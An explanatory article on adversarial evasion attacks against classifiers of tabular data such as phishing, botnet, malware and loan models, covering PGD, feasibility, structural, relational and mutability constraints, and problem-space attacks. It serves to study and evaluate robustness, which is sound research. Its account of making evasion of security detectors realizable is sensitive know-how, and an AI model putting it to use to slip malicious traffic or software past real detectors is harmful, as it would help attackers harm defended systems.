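# Feasibility constraints on adversarial examples: structural rules, relational rules and realizable attacks

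## What does it mean for an adversarial example to be feasible?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-known cases, a change to a photograph too faint for a person to notice makes the model name the wrong object. *NetDiffuser* (2026), a paper on deceiving network monitors, points out that research has concentrated on images. Models also classify loan applications, web pages, programs and network traffic, and in those settings an altered input can describe something that cannot exist. A single value may be illegal, like a loan with a negative duration, or legal values may contradict each other, like a web page on which every link is empty and a fifth of the links lead to other sites. An adversarial example is feasible when it satisfies every one of a stated set of rules about its domain, but this does not guarantee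 that anyone could build the thing it describes.

### Classifiers, attacks and budgets

Most of the models at issue are classifiers, which take a list of numbers, called features, and assign it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "phishing" and "legitimate". A neural network classifier usually has one output per class, each between 0 and 1 and all adding up to 1, and the largest output determines the label (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). With only two classes, a single score is enough, and the label depends on which side of a threshold the score falls.

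An evasion attack changes a model's input at the time of use, without changing the model. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) treat "evasion" and "adversarial examples" as two names for the same thing.

Without a limit on changes, an attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Each test therefore sets a perturbation budget, the largest permitted change from the original input, usually measured with one of three norms. The L0 norm is the number of features that differ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature. If an attack changes one feature by 0.3 and another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone, its L0 size is 2, its L2 size is 0.5 and its L∞ size is 0.4.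 An attacker can change every feature slightly under an L∞ budget, or a few features by any amount under an L0 budget.

To find a harmful change inside the budget, most white-box attacks (those that assume full knowledge of the model) use the gradient, which gives for each feature the direction that raises the model's error fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a single step, moving every feature by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.25, that one step drove the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work builds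 on:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the input after $t$ steps, $y$ is its correct class, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $L$ is the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse) and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations. The projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point within it. Under an L∞ budget, this means clipping each feature to its permitted range. For example, if a feature starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.03 and a step moves it to 0.54, the projection sets it to 0.53.

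The formula does not depend on what the features mean. The permitted region is a box around the original input, and PGD accepts any point in the box as valid.

### From a web page to a row of numbers

A phishing detector usually relies on a program that converts each web page into a row of features, such as the number of links, the percentage that lead to other sites, the percentage that lead nowhere, and a 0 or 1 for whether the code uses the "mailto" function. The classifier receives only this row. The pages make up the problem space, the rows make up the feature space, and the procedure that turns a page into a row is the feature mapping. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the mapping as $\varphi(z) = x$, where $z$ is the real object and $x$ its feature vector.

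Converting a page to a row is easy, but converting a row back to a page is often impossible because, as Pierazzi and colleagues explain, the mapping is in most cases neither one-to-one nor onto. Many pages share a row, since rewriting a paragraph of text changes none of the link counts, and many rows match no page. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), which presents an attack system for tabular data, gives the example of a row whose mailto feature is 0.5, although a page either uses the function or does not. The same row has 100% empty links and 20% external ones. No page can have these values, so an attacker who computes such a row has nothing to put online.

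Feature-space attacks edit the row, and problem-space attacks edit the page itself. PGD is a feature-space attack because it needs a gradient. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) notes that the feature mapping for software usually has neither an inverse nor a derivative, so an attacker can hardly use gradient methods on the program itself.

### Why images hardly raised the question

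With digital images the two spaces nearly coincide. The features are the pixels, so saving an altered list of pixel values to a file produces the altered picture. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the image literature as assuming by default that an attacker has full control over every feature. This is reasonable for images because a pixel can take any value in its range whatever its neighbours do, and the result may look noisy but is still an image. The only remaining constraint is the range, normally 0 to 255, which clipping enforces. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) contrasts images, where clipping is enough, with tables, which mix continuous, integer and categorical features, each with its own range.

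Images have one other small rule, which is that stored pixel values are discrete. Goodfellow and colleagues note that many formats store 8 bits per pixel, so anything finer than 1/255 of the range is lost on saving. An attack that computes in fractions can therefore produce values that these formats cannot store. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) therefore proposes measuring distances between whole-number images. The rule matters for an exact evaluation because rounding may undo a delicate attack, but a rounded image is still an image.

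For images, the budget also keeps the original label correct, because a small enough change is invisible and leaves the picture's meaning intact. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, shows that a small change to a table can make the original label wrong. Changing a loan applicant's status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature (an L0 change of 1), but it makes the applicant a worse risk, so a model that then refuses the loan has made no mistake.

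Tables also contain columns that follow from other columns. In the lending data that Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, used, the instalment $I$ depends on the loan amount $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the term $T$:

$$I = \frac{L R (1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of about 332. If an attack raises the amount by 1%, to 10,100, but leaves the instalment unchanged, the row describes a loan with inconsistent terms. A change of that size is well within what an image researcher would call imperceptible.

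Network traffic has many such rules, and the attacker also controls less of the record. Sheatsley and colleagues mention flags that exist only in TCP, services that belong to one protocol and not another, and round-trip times, which depend on the network and not on the sender. Even within security, domains can differ considerably. According to *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), the attacker directly controls most features of a phishing page's address, while some features of a network-flow record are fixed functions of others, so changing features freely produces records that no real flow could produce.

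Malicious software must still run and do harm after it is altered. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) worked with a detector that counted keywords in PDF files. Removing an embedded object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so they required that no keyword count decrease. Converting the altered counts back into a PDF was also easy, because an attacker who needs three more occurrences of a keyword can insert them.

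That early PDF work, like the attacks on spam filters before it, predates the image research with which adversarial examples are usually said to have begun. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words in a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, places the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues before the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that discovery, which concerned images, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and it drew many more researchers to the field. Researchers then developed the standard tools on images and applied them to other data. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the earliest attack on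 tabular inputs dates from 2018 and targets network intrusion detectors. The first attack presented without a specific application followed in 2019, and the number of papers peaked in 2021 before levelling off. Feasibility was the practical concern these papers discussed most often, though only 23 of the 53 made it a focus.

### Fooled, feasible, realizable

Papers on constrained data often conflate three properties of an altered input: whether the model misclassifies it, whether it is feasible, and whether it is realizable. An input is feasible if it satisfies the stated constraint set. It is realizable if the attacker could produce a real object that has exactly those features and still serves the attacker's purpose.

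An invented phishing detector illustrates the differences. It uses three features of a page: the number of links, the exact share of links that are external (lead to other sites), and whether the page has a password field (1 or 0). It flags a page as phishing when the page has a password field and more than 15% of its links are external. The constraint set requires a whole number of links, a share between 0% and 100%, and a 0 or 1 for the password field. The attacker starts from a phishing page with 20 links, five of them external.

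| Links | External share | Password field | Verdict | Feasible | Realizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% (original) | 1 | phishing | yes | yes |
| 20 | −5% | 1 | legitimate | no | no |
| 20 | 12% | 1 | legitimate | yes | no |
| 20 | 10% | 1 | legitimate | yes | yes |
| 20 | 20% | 1 | phishing | yes | yes |
| 20 | 25% | 0 | legitimate | yes | no |

A share of −5% fools the detector but breaks a rule. A share of 12% also fools it and breaks no stated rule, but it would require 2.4 of the page's 20 links to be external, which is impossible. At 10% the attack works, because the attacker can point three of the external links to their own server and leave the other two. At 20% the page can also be built, but the detector catches it. The page in the last row can be built too, but it no longer prompts for a password, so the attacker steals nothing. A feature-space test that carries over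 the label "phishing" from the original would still count it as a success, as in the employment example.

The 12% row passes only because nobody wrote down the rule it breaks. For this reason, Ben-Tov and colleagues call examples feasible "in terms of the chosen constraint set". Others use the word more broadly. For Dyrmishi and colleagues, it means valid under the rules of the application domain, whether or not anyone has listed them. A program can check feasibility in the narrower sense, but the word may mean very little when the list of constraints is short. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes AURORA, a robustness-testing tool with three conditions that make a row invalid. All three concern the encoding of categories, so the loan with the wrong instalment would pass.

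The list can also be too strict. Simonetto and colleagues observe that any feature vector computed from a real object satisfies all the constraints by construction. This must be true for the actual rules of a domain, but it need not be true for rules that an algorithm has inferred from a sample. If no page in the sample had more than 300 links, the algorithm may infer a maximum of 300, and a real page with 400 links then counts as infeasible.

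In practice, an attack can succeed completely at either misclassification or feasibility and fail completely at the other. Simonetto and colleagues found this in a 2021 experiment on records of botnet traffic. PGD made a neural network misclassify all 389 records, but none of the altered records satisfied the constraints. The team then passed PGD's output to a solver, a program that looks for nearby values that obey every rule. All 389 records were now feasible, but the network misclassified none of them. A search method that the team designed to pursue both goals at once succeeded on every record.

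Realizability is harder to establish, and recent studies do not always establish it. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested a newer type of classifier, which is pretrained on other tables and labels new rows using examples supplied at the time of use. Their PGD-style attack on network-traffic data kept each feature within its observed range but let every feature change and enforced no rules between features. In most settings, it changed the models' predictions more often than random noise of the same size did. Nassiri and colleagues call the result "model-space vulnerability" and decline to infer that an attacker could generate the traffic.

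## How do structural constraints differ from relational constraints?

A structural constraint fixes the type, range, permitted values or category encoding of a single feature. A relational constraint ties two or more features together. A program can check structural constraints one column at a time, but it has to compare several columns of the same row to check a relational constraint. Nassiri and colleagues enforced only structural constraints in their attack on network traffic.

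These definitions follow Ben-Tov and colleagues, who call them "structure" and "relation" constraints. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* uses the same division for its tests on tabular data. Structural constraints are usually easy to find, because whoever designed the features had to decide their types and ranges. Relational constraints are seldom written down, so someone has to supply them from domain knowledge or extract them from data with an algorithm.

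### A phishing page and a flow record

The impossible phishing row in Ben-Tov and colleagues' example breaks both a structural rule and a relational rule. The mailto value of 0.5 breaks the structural rule, and rounding it to 0 or 1 fixes that violation regardless of the other values in the row.

A row with 100% empty links and 20% external links violates a relational constraint. Each percentage is valid on its own, but no link can be both empty and external, so the two shares cannot add up to more than 100%. Nothing in the row shows which number is wrong. A repair could lower the external share to 0%, lower the empty share to 80%, or change both, and each of these would describe a different page.

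Records of network traffic often contain an exact equation. Suppose a monitor stores three numbers about a computer's traffic: the total bytes sent $a$, the number of connections $b$ and the average bytes per connection $c$. By definition,

$$a = b \times c$$

The record (2000, 10, 200) is possible, since 10 connections of 200 bytes carry 2,000 bytes. The record (1800, 11, 220) passes every check on individual features but is impossible, because 11 connections of 220 bytes carry 2,420 bytes, not 1,800.

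This rule exists only because someone chose to store the average, $c$, next to the two numbers that determine it. In *FENCE*, an attack framework for constrained data, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) separate relations like this one, which arise when engineers compute several features from the same data, from relations that already hold in the raw data. They trained botnet detectors on two versions of the same traffic. One version used the fields of single connections, such as duration, bytes and packets, and had no mathematical dependencies, only domain rules such as a limit on packet size. The other summarised the traffic on each port, minute by minute, in 756 features. Many of these were totals, minima and maxima of the same quantities, so a change to one forced changes to others. The summarised version also produced the better detector, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks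 and false alarms) of 0.97 at best, against 0.70. Engineers therefore have a good reason to choose features that bring more relational constraints.

### The shape of the feasible region

Let $D_1$ be the set of legal values for the first feature, $D_2$ the set for the second, and so on up to $D_d$. A row satisfies all the structural constraints exactly when each value lies in its own set. The legal rows therefore form a product of separate sets:

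$$D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_d$$

For two continuous features with fixed ranges, the legal rows form a rectangle. For two whole-number features, they form a grid of points. Either way, a program can repair each feature separately. The squared distance between two rows is a sum with one term per feature, so choosing the nearest legal value for each feature also gives the nearest legal row. If an attack produces the flow record (1800.4, 10.7, −3), rounding the first two values and clipping the third at zero gives (1800, 11, 0).

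That record satisfies the structural constraints but is impossible, since 11 connections of 0 bytes each cannot total 1,800 bytes. Relational constraints exclude combinations of values that are each valid on their own, and how many they exclude depends on their form. For example, the rule that the percentages of empty and external links add up to at most 100% excludes half of the possible pairs.

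An equation rules out almost all structurally legal records. Suppose the total bytes $a$ can be any whole number from 0 to 10,000. For any given $b$ and $c$, at most one of those 10,001 totals is correct, so at most one structurally legal record in 10,001 satisfies $a = b \times c$. If the values are continuous, the records that satisfy the equation form a surface in three-dimensional space. A surface has no volume, so a point drawn at random from the space lands on it with probability zero. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) describes equality constraints in general as a "lower-dimensional manifold" inside the space of all possible outputs.

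Gradient attacks miss the surface too. Suppose one step changes the three values of a possible record by $\Delta a$, $\Delta b$ and $\Delta c$. Multiplying out $(b + \Delta b)(c + \Delta c)$ shows that the new record is possible only if

$$\Delta a = c\,\Delta b + b\,\Delta c + \Delta b\,\Delta c$$

Total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Starting from (2000, 10, 200), adding one connection and 20 bytes per connection therefore requires a total of 11 × 220 = 2420 bytes, an increase of 420. The impossible record (1800, 11, 220) instead has 200 fewer bytes than the original. PGD sets the direction of each change from the model's gradient and the size from a preset step. Neither depends on the equation, so the three changes would satisfy it only by coincidence.

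Experimental results are consistent with the geometry. In the botnet experiment from the previous section, PGD fooled the detector on every record but produced no feasible records. Simonetto and colleagues ran the same attack on 4,000 loan requests, and it fooled the network on 22.2% of them, again without producing any feasible rows. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) counted an attack as successful only if the altered row both fooled the model and satisfied the constraints. By that measure, PGD succeeded on 0.0% of loan requests and 2.2% of records from an intrusion-detection dataset.

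PGD did better on sensor readings from a water-treatment plant, reaching 32.8%. Nishad and colleagues had no known rules for that plant, so they derived a linear inequality from normal readings and allowed a margin of one standard deviation. Such a rule allows a region with volume, which is much easier to stay inside than the surface defined by an equality. But the form of the rule does not fully explain the result, because PGD reached only 1.0% at a water-distribution plant under a rule of the same form. The model there may have been harder to fool, since the team's own constraint-aware attack reached 25.6% at the distribution plant and 91.2% at the treatment plant.

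Relational constraints can also make the feasible region non-convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The flow records (2000, 10, 200) and (2000, 20, 100) are both possible because the first value equals the product of the other two. The record halfway between them, (2000, 15, 150), is invalid because 15 × 150 is 2250.

Non-convexity also makes it harder to search for a feasible point step by step. Dogoulis and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional energy landscape from chemistry, where gradient descent often stopped in a local minimum and the Newton–Raphson method often stopped at a saddle point. Structural constraints can also leave gaps between legal values. For example, a feature that must be 0 or 1 can't be 0.5. But each gap involves only one feature, and rounding gives a legal value.

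### Linear, non-linear and logical relations

A linear relation constrains a sum of features, each multiplied by a constant. Chernikova and Oprea's second application, a detector of malicious web domains, uses as features the fractions of connections that carry empty, HTML, image and other content. These four fractions must add up to 1, so the values 0.2, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.34 are valid, but 0.5, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.4 are not, because they add up to 1.36. The points that satisfy a linear equation still form a thin region, but the region is flat, so a point halfway between two valid points is also valid if the features are continuous.

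A non-linear relation multiplies or divides features by one another, or raises them to powers. The flow rule $a = b \times c$ is a simple example, and the loan instalment formula, in which the length of the loan appears as an exponent, is a more complicated one.

A logical relation is a condition of the form "if this holds, then that must hold". For instance, if a flow uses the UDP protocol, its count of TCP flags must be 0. The feasible region is therefore the union of two pieces, the flows that do not use UDP and the flows whose count is 0. An attack that switches a TCP flow with four flags to UDP must also set the count to 0. The model's gradient does little to help find such a move, because it describes the effect of small changes and a protocol cannot change gradually.

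Simonetto and colleagues designed a small language that expresses all of these rules with arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". They then listed the relations in four datasets:

| Data | Relations | Linear | Non-linear | If–then | An example from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan requests | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | the instalment formula |
| Botnet traffic | 360 | 326 | 34 | 0 | packets are at most 1,500 bytes |
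| Windows programs | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | certain imports number fewer than all imports |
| Web addresses | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 | the hostname is no longer than the full address |

The table's categories are not firm, because some relations can be rewritten in linear form. This may be why *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) differs from the table in describing all 360 botnet relations and all 14 web-address relations as linear. For example, "bytes divided by packets is at most 1,500" contains a division, but multiplying both sides by the number of packets gives "bytes are at most 1,500 times packets", which is linear. If $p$ and $q$ can only be 0 or 1, "if $p$ is 1, then $q$ is 1" means the same as $p \le q$. Even the flow rule becomes linear if the dataset stores logarithms, because $\log a = \log b + \log c$.

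Nishad and colleagues write every constraint, structural or relational, as $g(x) \le b$, where $g$ is any differentiable function of the features and $b$ is a fixed limit. This form covers both a bound on one feature and a limit on the ratio of two. An equation becomes a pair of inequalities, one in each direction. In this notation, structural and relational constraints differ only in how many features $g$ involves.

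### One-hot encoding and other borderline cases

Features can be hard to count because a model's inputs do not always match the columns of the original table. Neural networks take numerical inputs, so engineers commonly use one-hot encoding, which replaces a categorical feature with several inputs, one per category. If the possible protocols are TCP, UDP and ICMP, then UDP becomes (0, 1, 0). The encoding is valid when exactly one input is 1 and the rest are 0.

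The rule concerns a single original feature, the protocol, but it couples three of the model's inputs. Ben-Tov and colleagues class it as a structure constraint. Chernikova and Oprea also call it a structural dependency, yet they express it as a sum over several inputs,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i = 1, \qquad x_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

and list it beside ratios between different features.

Rounding each input separately can produce an invalid result. For example, (0.6, 0.7, 0.1) becomes (1, 1, 0), a flow with two protocols, and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0, 0, 0), a flow with none. Only three of the eight combinations of three binary inputs are valid, and with ten categories, only 10 of 1,024 are.

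The difficulty disappears if the program treats the three inputs as one block. It then picks one of three categories, and the choice does not depend on any other feature. The feasible region is again a product of separate sets, with the block in place of a single column. This is a good reason to class one-hot encoding as structural, as long as "feature" means the original column and not a single model input. Ben-Tov and colleagues apply the same reasoning to TabNet, a neural network that represents each category by several continuous numbers, which together must match one of the legal categories.

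Whether the limit of 1,500 bytes per packet is structural or relational also depends on the table's columns. If the table has a column for packet size, the limit is a range for one feature and therefore structural. It becomes relational in a table that stores total bytes and total packets, because it then ties two features together. For example, one of Chernikova and Oprea's attacks added 112,404 bytes of traffic in 87 packets, an average of 1,292 bytes per packet. Each total could also occur in other records, but 112,404 bytes could not travel in fewer than 75 packets.

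Some relational constraints involve more than one row. Ben-Tov and colleagues use denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of values in a pair of rows. For example, a rule that no two customers share an account number can only be enforced by comparing rows.

### Mutability constraints

Structural and relational constraints describe the altered row, while mutability constraints describe the change the attacker made to the original. A program therefore needs both rows to check a mutability constraint. For example, A is a valid blood group, but a patient with blood group B cannot change to it.

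In Chernikova and Oprea's experiments, the attacker could only add traffic, so that the malicious software would keep working. An attacker who starts from the flow record (2000, 10, 200) cannot reach (1800, 9, 200), because that would require removing a connection. The second record still satisfies the flow rule, and another computer may well produce it. An attacker who starts from (1600, 8, 200) can reach it by adding one connection of 200 bytes.

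Relational constraints can fix the value of a feature that nobody has declared immutable. If an attacker can change neither the total bytes nor the number of connections, the average bytes per connection cannot change either. Relational constraints can also make a feature decrease when the attacker only adds traffic. Adding one connection of 90 bytes to (2000, 10, 200) gives (2090, 11, 190), so the average falls. A rule that no value in the record may decrease would wrongly exclude this attack. Mutability constraints therefore have to distinguish the quantities that the attacker controls directly from those that follow from them.

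Researchers build mutability into attacks in different ways. The constraint language of Simonetto and colleagues includes the original value of each feature as a term, so a rule can require that a feature equal its original value or not fall below it. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) describes a simpler method for immutable features, which sets their part of the gradient to zero so that the attack never changes them. In the botnet data, Chernikova and Oprea let the attacker modify 432 of the 756 features, and Simonetto and colleagues, who used the same features, counted the other 324 as immutable.

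Some definitions of feasibility combine immutability, data types and relationships between features. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022), for example, defines feasible examples as the points that satisfy all three kinds of constraint. With only data types and relationships, the set of feasible points is the same for every attack, but adding immutability makes it depend on the original row. If blood group is immutable, two patients with different blood groups have different feasible examples.

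### How many attacks handle each kind

A 2025 review of 53 papers, by Dyrmishi and colleagues, groups constraints into three categories. "Structural constraints" cover types, ranges and encodings, including one-hot encoding, which matches the definition above. "Mutability constraints" are a separate category. "Inter-feature dependencies" correspond to relational constraints but are somewhat broader, because they include statistical dependencies. These have exceptions, unlike the rule that a total debt must equal the sum of its parts. For example, people with higher incomes tend to take larger loans, but some don't. An attack that breaks such a correlation may produce a row that is unusual but not necessarily impossible.

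Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy divide feasibility constraints into four types. "Boundaries" and "type" constraints are structural, "feature relationships" are relational, and "immutability" is the strictest mutability constraint.

According to the review, 44 of the 53 papers address feasibility in some way. Structural constraints are the most common, appearing in 38 papers, followed by mutability constraints in 33. Only 28 papers handle dependencies between features, which Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute to the complexity of these dependencies. The other 25 omit them or mention them only as a limitation or future work.

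Even the count of 28 may be too high. In 19 of those papers, the attack enforces the dependencies explicitly, for example by moving each altered row to a point that satisfies the rules. Thirteen papers, including some of the 19, use implicit methods, mostly generative models that learn to produce rows resembling the training data. The review cites a finding by Stoian and colleagues that up to 99% of the rows from such models can violate the constraints. This is unsurprising because a model that learns a surface approximately produces points close to it, and a point close to the surface still breaks the equation.

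Researchers also disagree about whether an attack that handles relations implicitly counts as supporting them. Ben-Tov and colleagues say that an attack by Mathov and colleagues handles relations through a trained encoder, a network that learns a compressed representation of the data. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy list the same attack as having no support for relations, under a stricter standard that requires an attack to accept and enforce stated rules.

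The review's figures for overlaps may not be reliable. It reports that 13 papers handle all three kinds of constraint, five handle only structural constraints and five handle only dependencies between features. If 44 papers address feasibility, the remaining 21 can handle at most two kinds each, so the totals for the three kinds can add up to at most 39 + 10 + 42 = 91. The reported totals of 38, 33 and 28 add up to 99, so at least one published number must be wrong.

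## Why should an attack have to respect the rules of the problem space?

Nassiri and colleagues recommend that future evaluations enforce rules between features, as well as limits on which features can change. The usual reason for such rules is that an attacker edits a real object, not the feature vector. If no real object has a certain vector, the model will never have to classify that vector, so the model's output for it does not matter.

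### The argument from the feature mapping

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The attacker can change real objects, such as web pages, programs or network traffic, but cannot write feature vectors.
2. The model receives only the vectors that the feature mapping computes from real objects.
3. No real object produces a vector that breaks a rule of the domain.
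4. Therefore, a vector that breaks a rule of the domain never reaches the model, and an attack that needs such a vector cannot take place.

The rules describe what the feature mapping can output, unlike a perturbation budget, which an experimenter chooses and a real attacker can ignore. For example, total bytes must equal the number of connections times the average bytes per connection. The monitor calculates that average by dividing the bytes it counts by the connections it counts, so every record it writes satisfies the equation (up to rounding), whatever traffic the attacker sends. An attacker has to enforce the rule deliberately only when computing the attack on feature vectors.

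The argument excludes only feature vectors that don't correspond to any real object. Some of the remaining vectors belong to objects that are useless to the attacker, like the phishing page without a password field, or that this particular attacker cannot make. Excluding those too requires a description of the attacker's abilities and goals.

### Four constraints on the attacker's object

In the formal account by Pierazzi and colleagues, the attacker applies a sequence of transformations $\mathbf{T}$ to the original object $z$. The resulting object $\mathbf{T}(z)$ must meet four kinds of constraint.

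Available transformations are the edits an attacker can make automatically. For example, an attacker may be able to add code to a program but not to remove any safely.

Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what the original did, in the respects that matter to the attacker. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define the constraint through a suite of automated tests on which both objects must give the same results. A typical test runs both programs on the same input and compares the outputs. An altered program can therefore satisfy the constraint and still behave differently in ways the tests don't cover.

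An object is plausible if a person who inspects it would take it for genuine. Checking this usually requires human judges, and earlier researchers ran user studies to find out whether altered source code looked hand-written.

Robustness to preprocessing means that the attack survives clean-up steps that involve no machine learning, such as compressing an image or deleting code that never runs. Pierazzi and colleagues fault an Android attack by Grosse and colleagues on this point. The attack only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions, and a defender could detect permissions that the app never uses. Their formal definition is stricter than this example suggests, because it requires preprocessing to leave the object unchanged. An adversarial photograph that compression alters slightly would not meet this definition, even if it still fools the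 model.

The first two constraints follow from the attacker's abilities and goals, while the other two depend on the defender. Malware has to look plausible only if an analyst opens it, and it has to survive a clean-up step only if the defender runs one.

Pierazzi and colleagues write $\Gamma$ for the four constraints together and $\Omega$ for the constraints on feature vectors. They treat $\Omega$ as a consequence of $\Gamma$, so every change that satisfies $\Gamma$ also satisfies $\Omega$. If an attacker can only add code, for instance, then a feature that counts calls to the operating system cannot fall. $\Gamma$ can be stricter than $\Omega$ because some problem-space constraints have no equivalent among the features. An attacker may want to keep a program about as large as harmless ones, but $\Omega$ cannot include this constraint if the feature vector does not record size.

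Preserved semantics is especially hard to express in features. Many public datasets contain only the vectors, so nobody can replay an altered network flow to see whether it still does harm. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) instead kept each feature within the range observed for the record's original class. In its network data, the packet rates of denial-of-service floods lay between about 0.75 and 1 on a normalised scale, so an altered flood's packet rate had to stay in that range. This rule ensures that each value is typical of some attack, but the values together may not describe traffic that would overload anything.

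### Side-effect features

Suppose that a gradient attack on the flow record (2000, 10, 200) asks for 90 more bytes and no other change. The attacker could send the 90 bytes over an existing connection, which gives (2090, 10, 209), or open a new connection for them, which gives (2090, 11, 190). Both methods also change the average, and the second changes the number of connections. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. If $x$ is the original vector, $\delta$ the change that the attack asked for and $\eta$ the side effects, the model receives

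$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

Here $\delta$ is (90, 0, 0), while $\eta$ is (0, 0, 9) for the existing connection and (0, 1, −10) for the new one.

An attack can account for these side effects in advance because they follow from a known equation. This is rarely possible in software. To insert a call to a system function, the attacker must also supply valid parameters and import whatever the function depends on, and each addition may count as a feature. The attacker may also have to rename parts of the inserted code that clash with names in the host program, so the same insertion can have different side effects in different programs. Relational constraints are, in effect, the side effects that someone has been able to specify in advance.

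Side effects do not follow the model's gradient, so they can help or hinder the attack. They cannot improve on the best change that $\Omega$ allows, because the final vector, side effects included, also satisfies $\Omega$. If the original change only just crossed the decision boundary, the side effects may carry the object further across or push it back. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that the best attack on real packets may not resemble the vector that a feature-space attack aimed for. An attacker may therefore do better by trying transformations and computing the features that each one produces, as Pierazzi and colleagues did for Android malware.

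### When a feature-space attack is necessary, and when it is enough

Two theorems by Pierazzi and colleagues connect attacks on vectors with attacks on objects. Let $h_i(x)$ be the model's score for class $i$, so that the model chooses the class with the highest score. For a class $t$ that the attacker wants, define

$$f_t(x) = \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x) - h_t(x)$$

This number is negative exactly when $t$ scores higher than every other class.

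By Theorem 1, a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints $\Omega$. If some valid transformation sequence $\mathbf{T}$ makes the model assign $\mathbf{T}(z)$ to class $t$, then some change $\delta$ satisfies $\Omega$ and gives $f_t(x + \delta) < 0$.

To see why, take any successful $\mathbf{T}$ and let $\delta$ be the total change in the features, side effects included:

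$$\delta = \varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) - x$$

Then $x + \delta$ is the vector that the model receives, so $f_t(x + \delta)$ is negative. The perturbation $\delta$ satisfies $\Omega$ because $\mathbf{T}$ satisfies $\Gamma$ and $\Omega$ is no stricter than $\Gamma$. The proof does not require inverting or differentiating the feature mapping.

By the contrapositive of the theorem, a defender who proves that no change within $\Omega$ fools the model also rules out every valid attack on the real object. A failed run of PGD is not such a proof, because PGD can miss a change that exists.

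The theorem no longer holds if the written constraints exclude something that the attacker can build. Pierazzi and colleagues avoid this by deriving $\Omega$ from $\Gamma$, but in practice people write the constraints by hand or infer them from data. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* gives an example with three network services. SSH runs only over the TCP protocol, NTP runs only over UDP, and DNS can use either. The learning algorithm starts with every candidate rule and deletes each rule that some observed record breaks. If the sample contained no DNS traffic over TCP, the algorithm would keep the rule that forbids it. If a detector then missed malicious traffic only when it travels as DNS over TCP, a search under the learned rules would find no attack, even though one exists.

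Theorem 1 therefore needs a complete constraint set, meaning one that accepts everything possible, or at least everything this attacker can build. Rules learned in this way from the full set of candidates are complete only if the sample contains every possible observation, as *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* acknowledges. Hand-written rules can also be incomplete. AURORA, the testing tool by Silva and colleagues, rejects any row in which a one-hot category has no active value. They concede that this pattern can occur when an input leaves the column out, but they reject it because the attack methods cannot distinguish an omitted value from a true zero.

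Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that a feature-space attack exists under $\Omega$, and that for every $\delta$ satisfying $\Omega$ there is a valid transformation sequence with

$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta$$

Under these assumptions, a problem-space attack exists. Some $\delta$ fools the model, and by the second assumption there is an object with exactly the perturbed features, so no side effects can stop it from fooling the model too.

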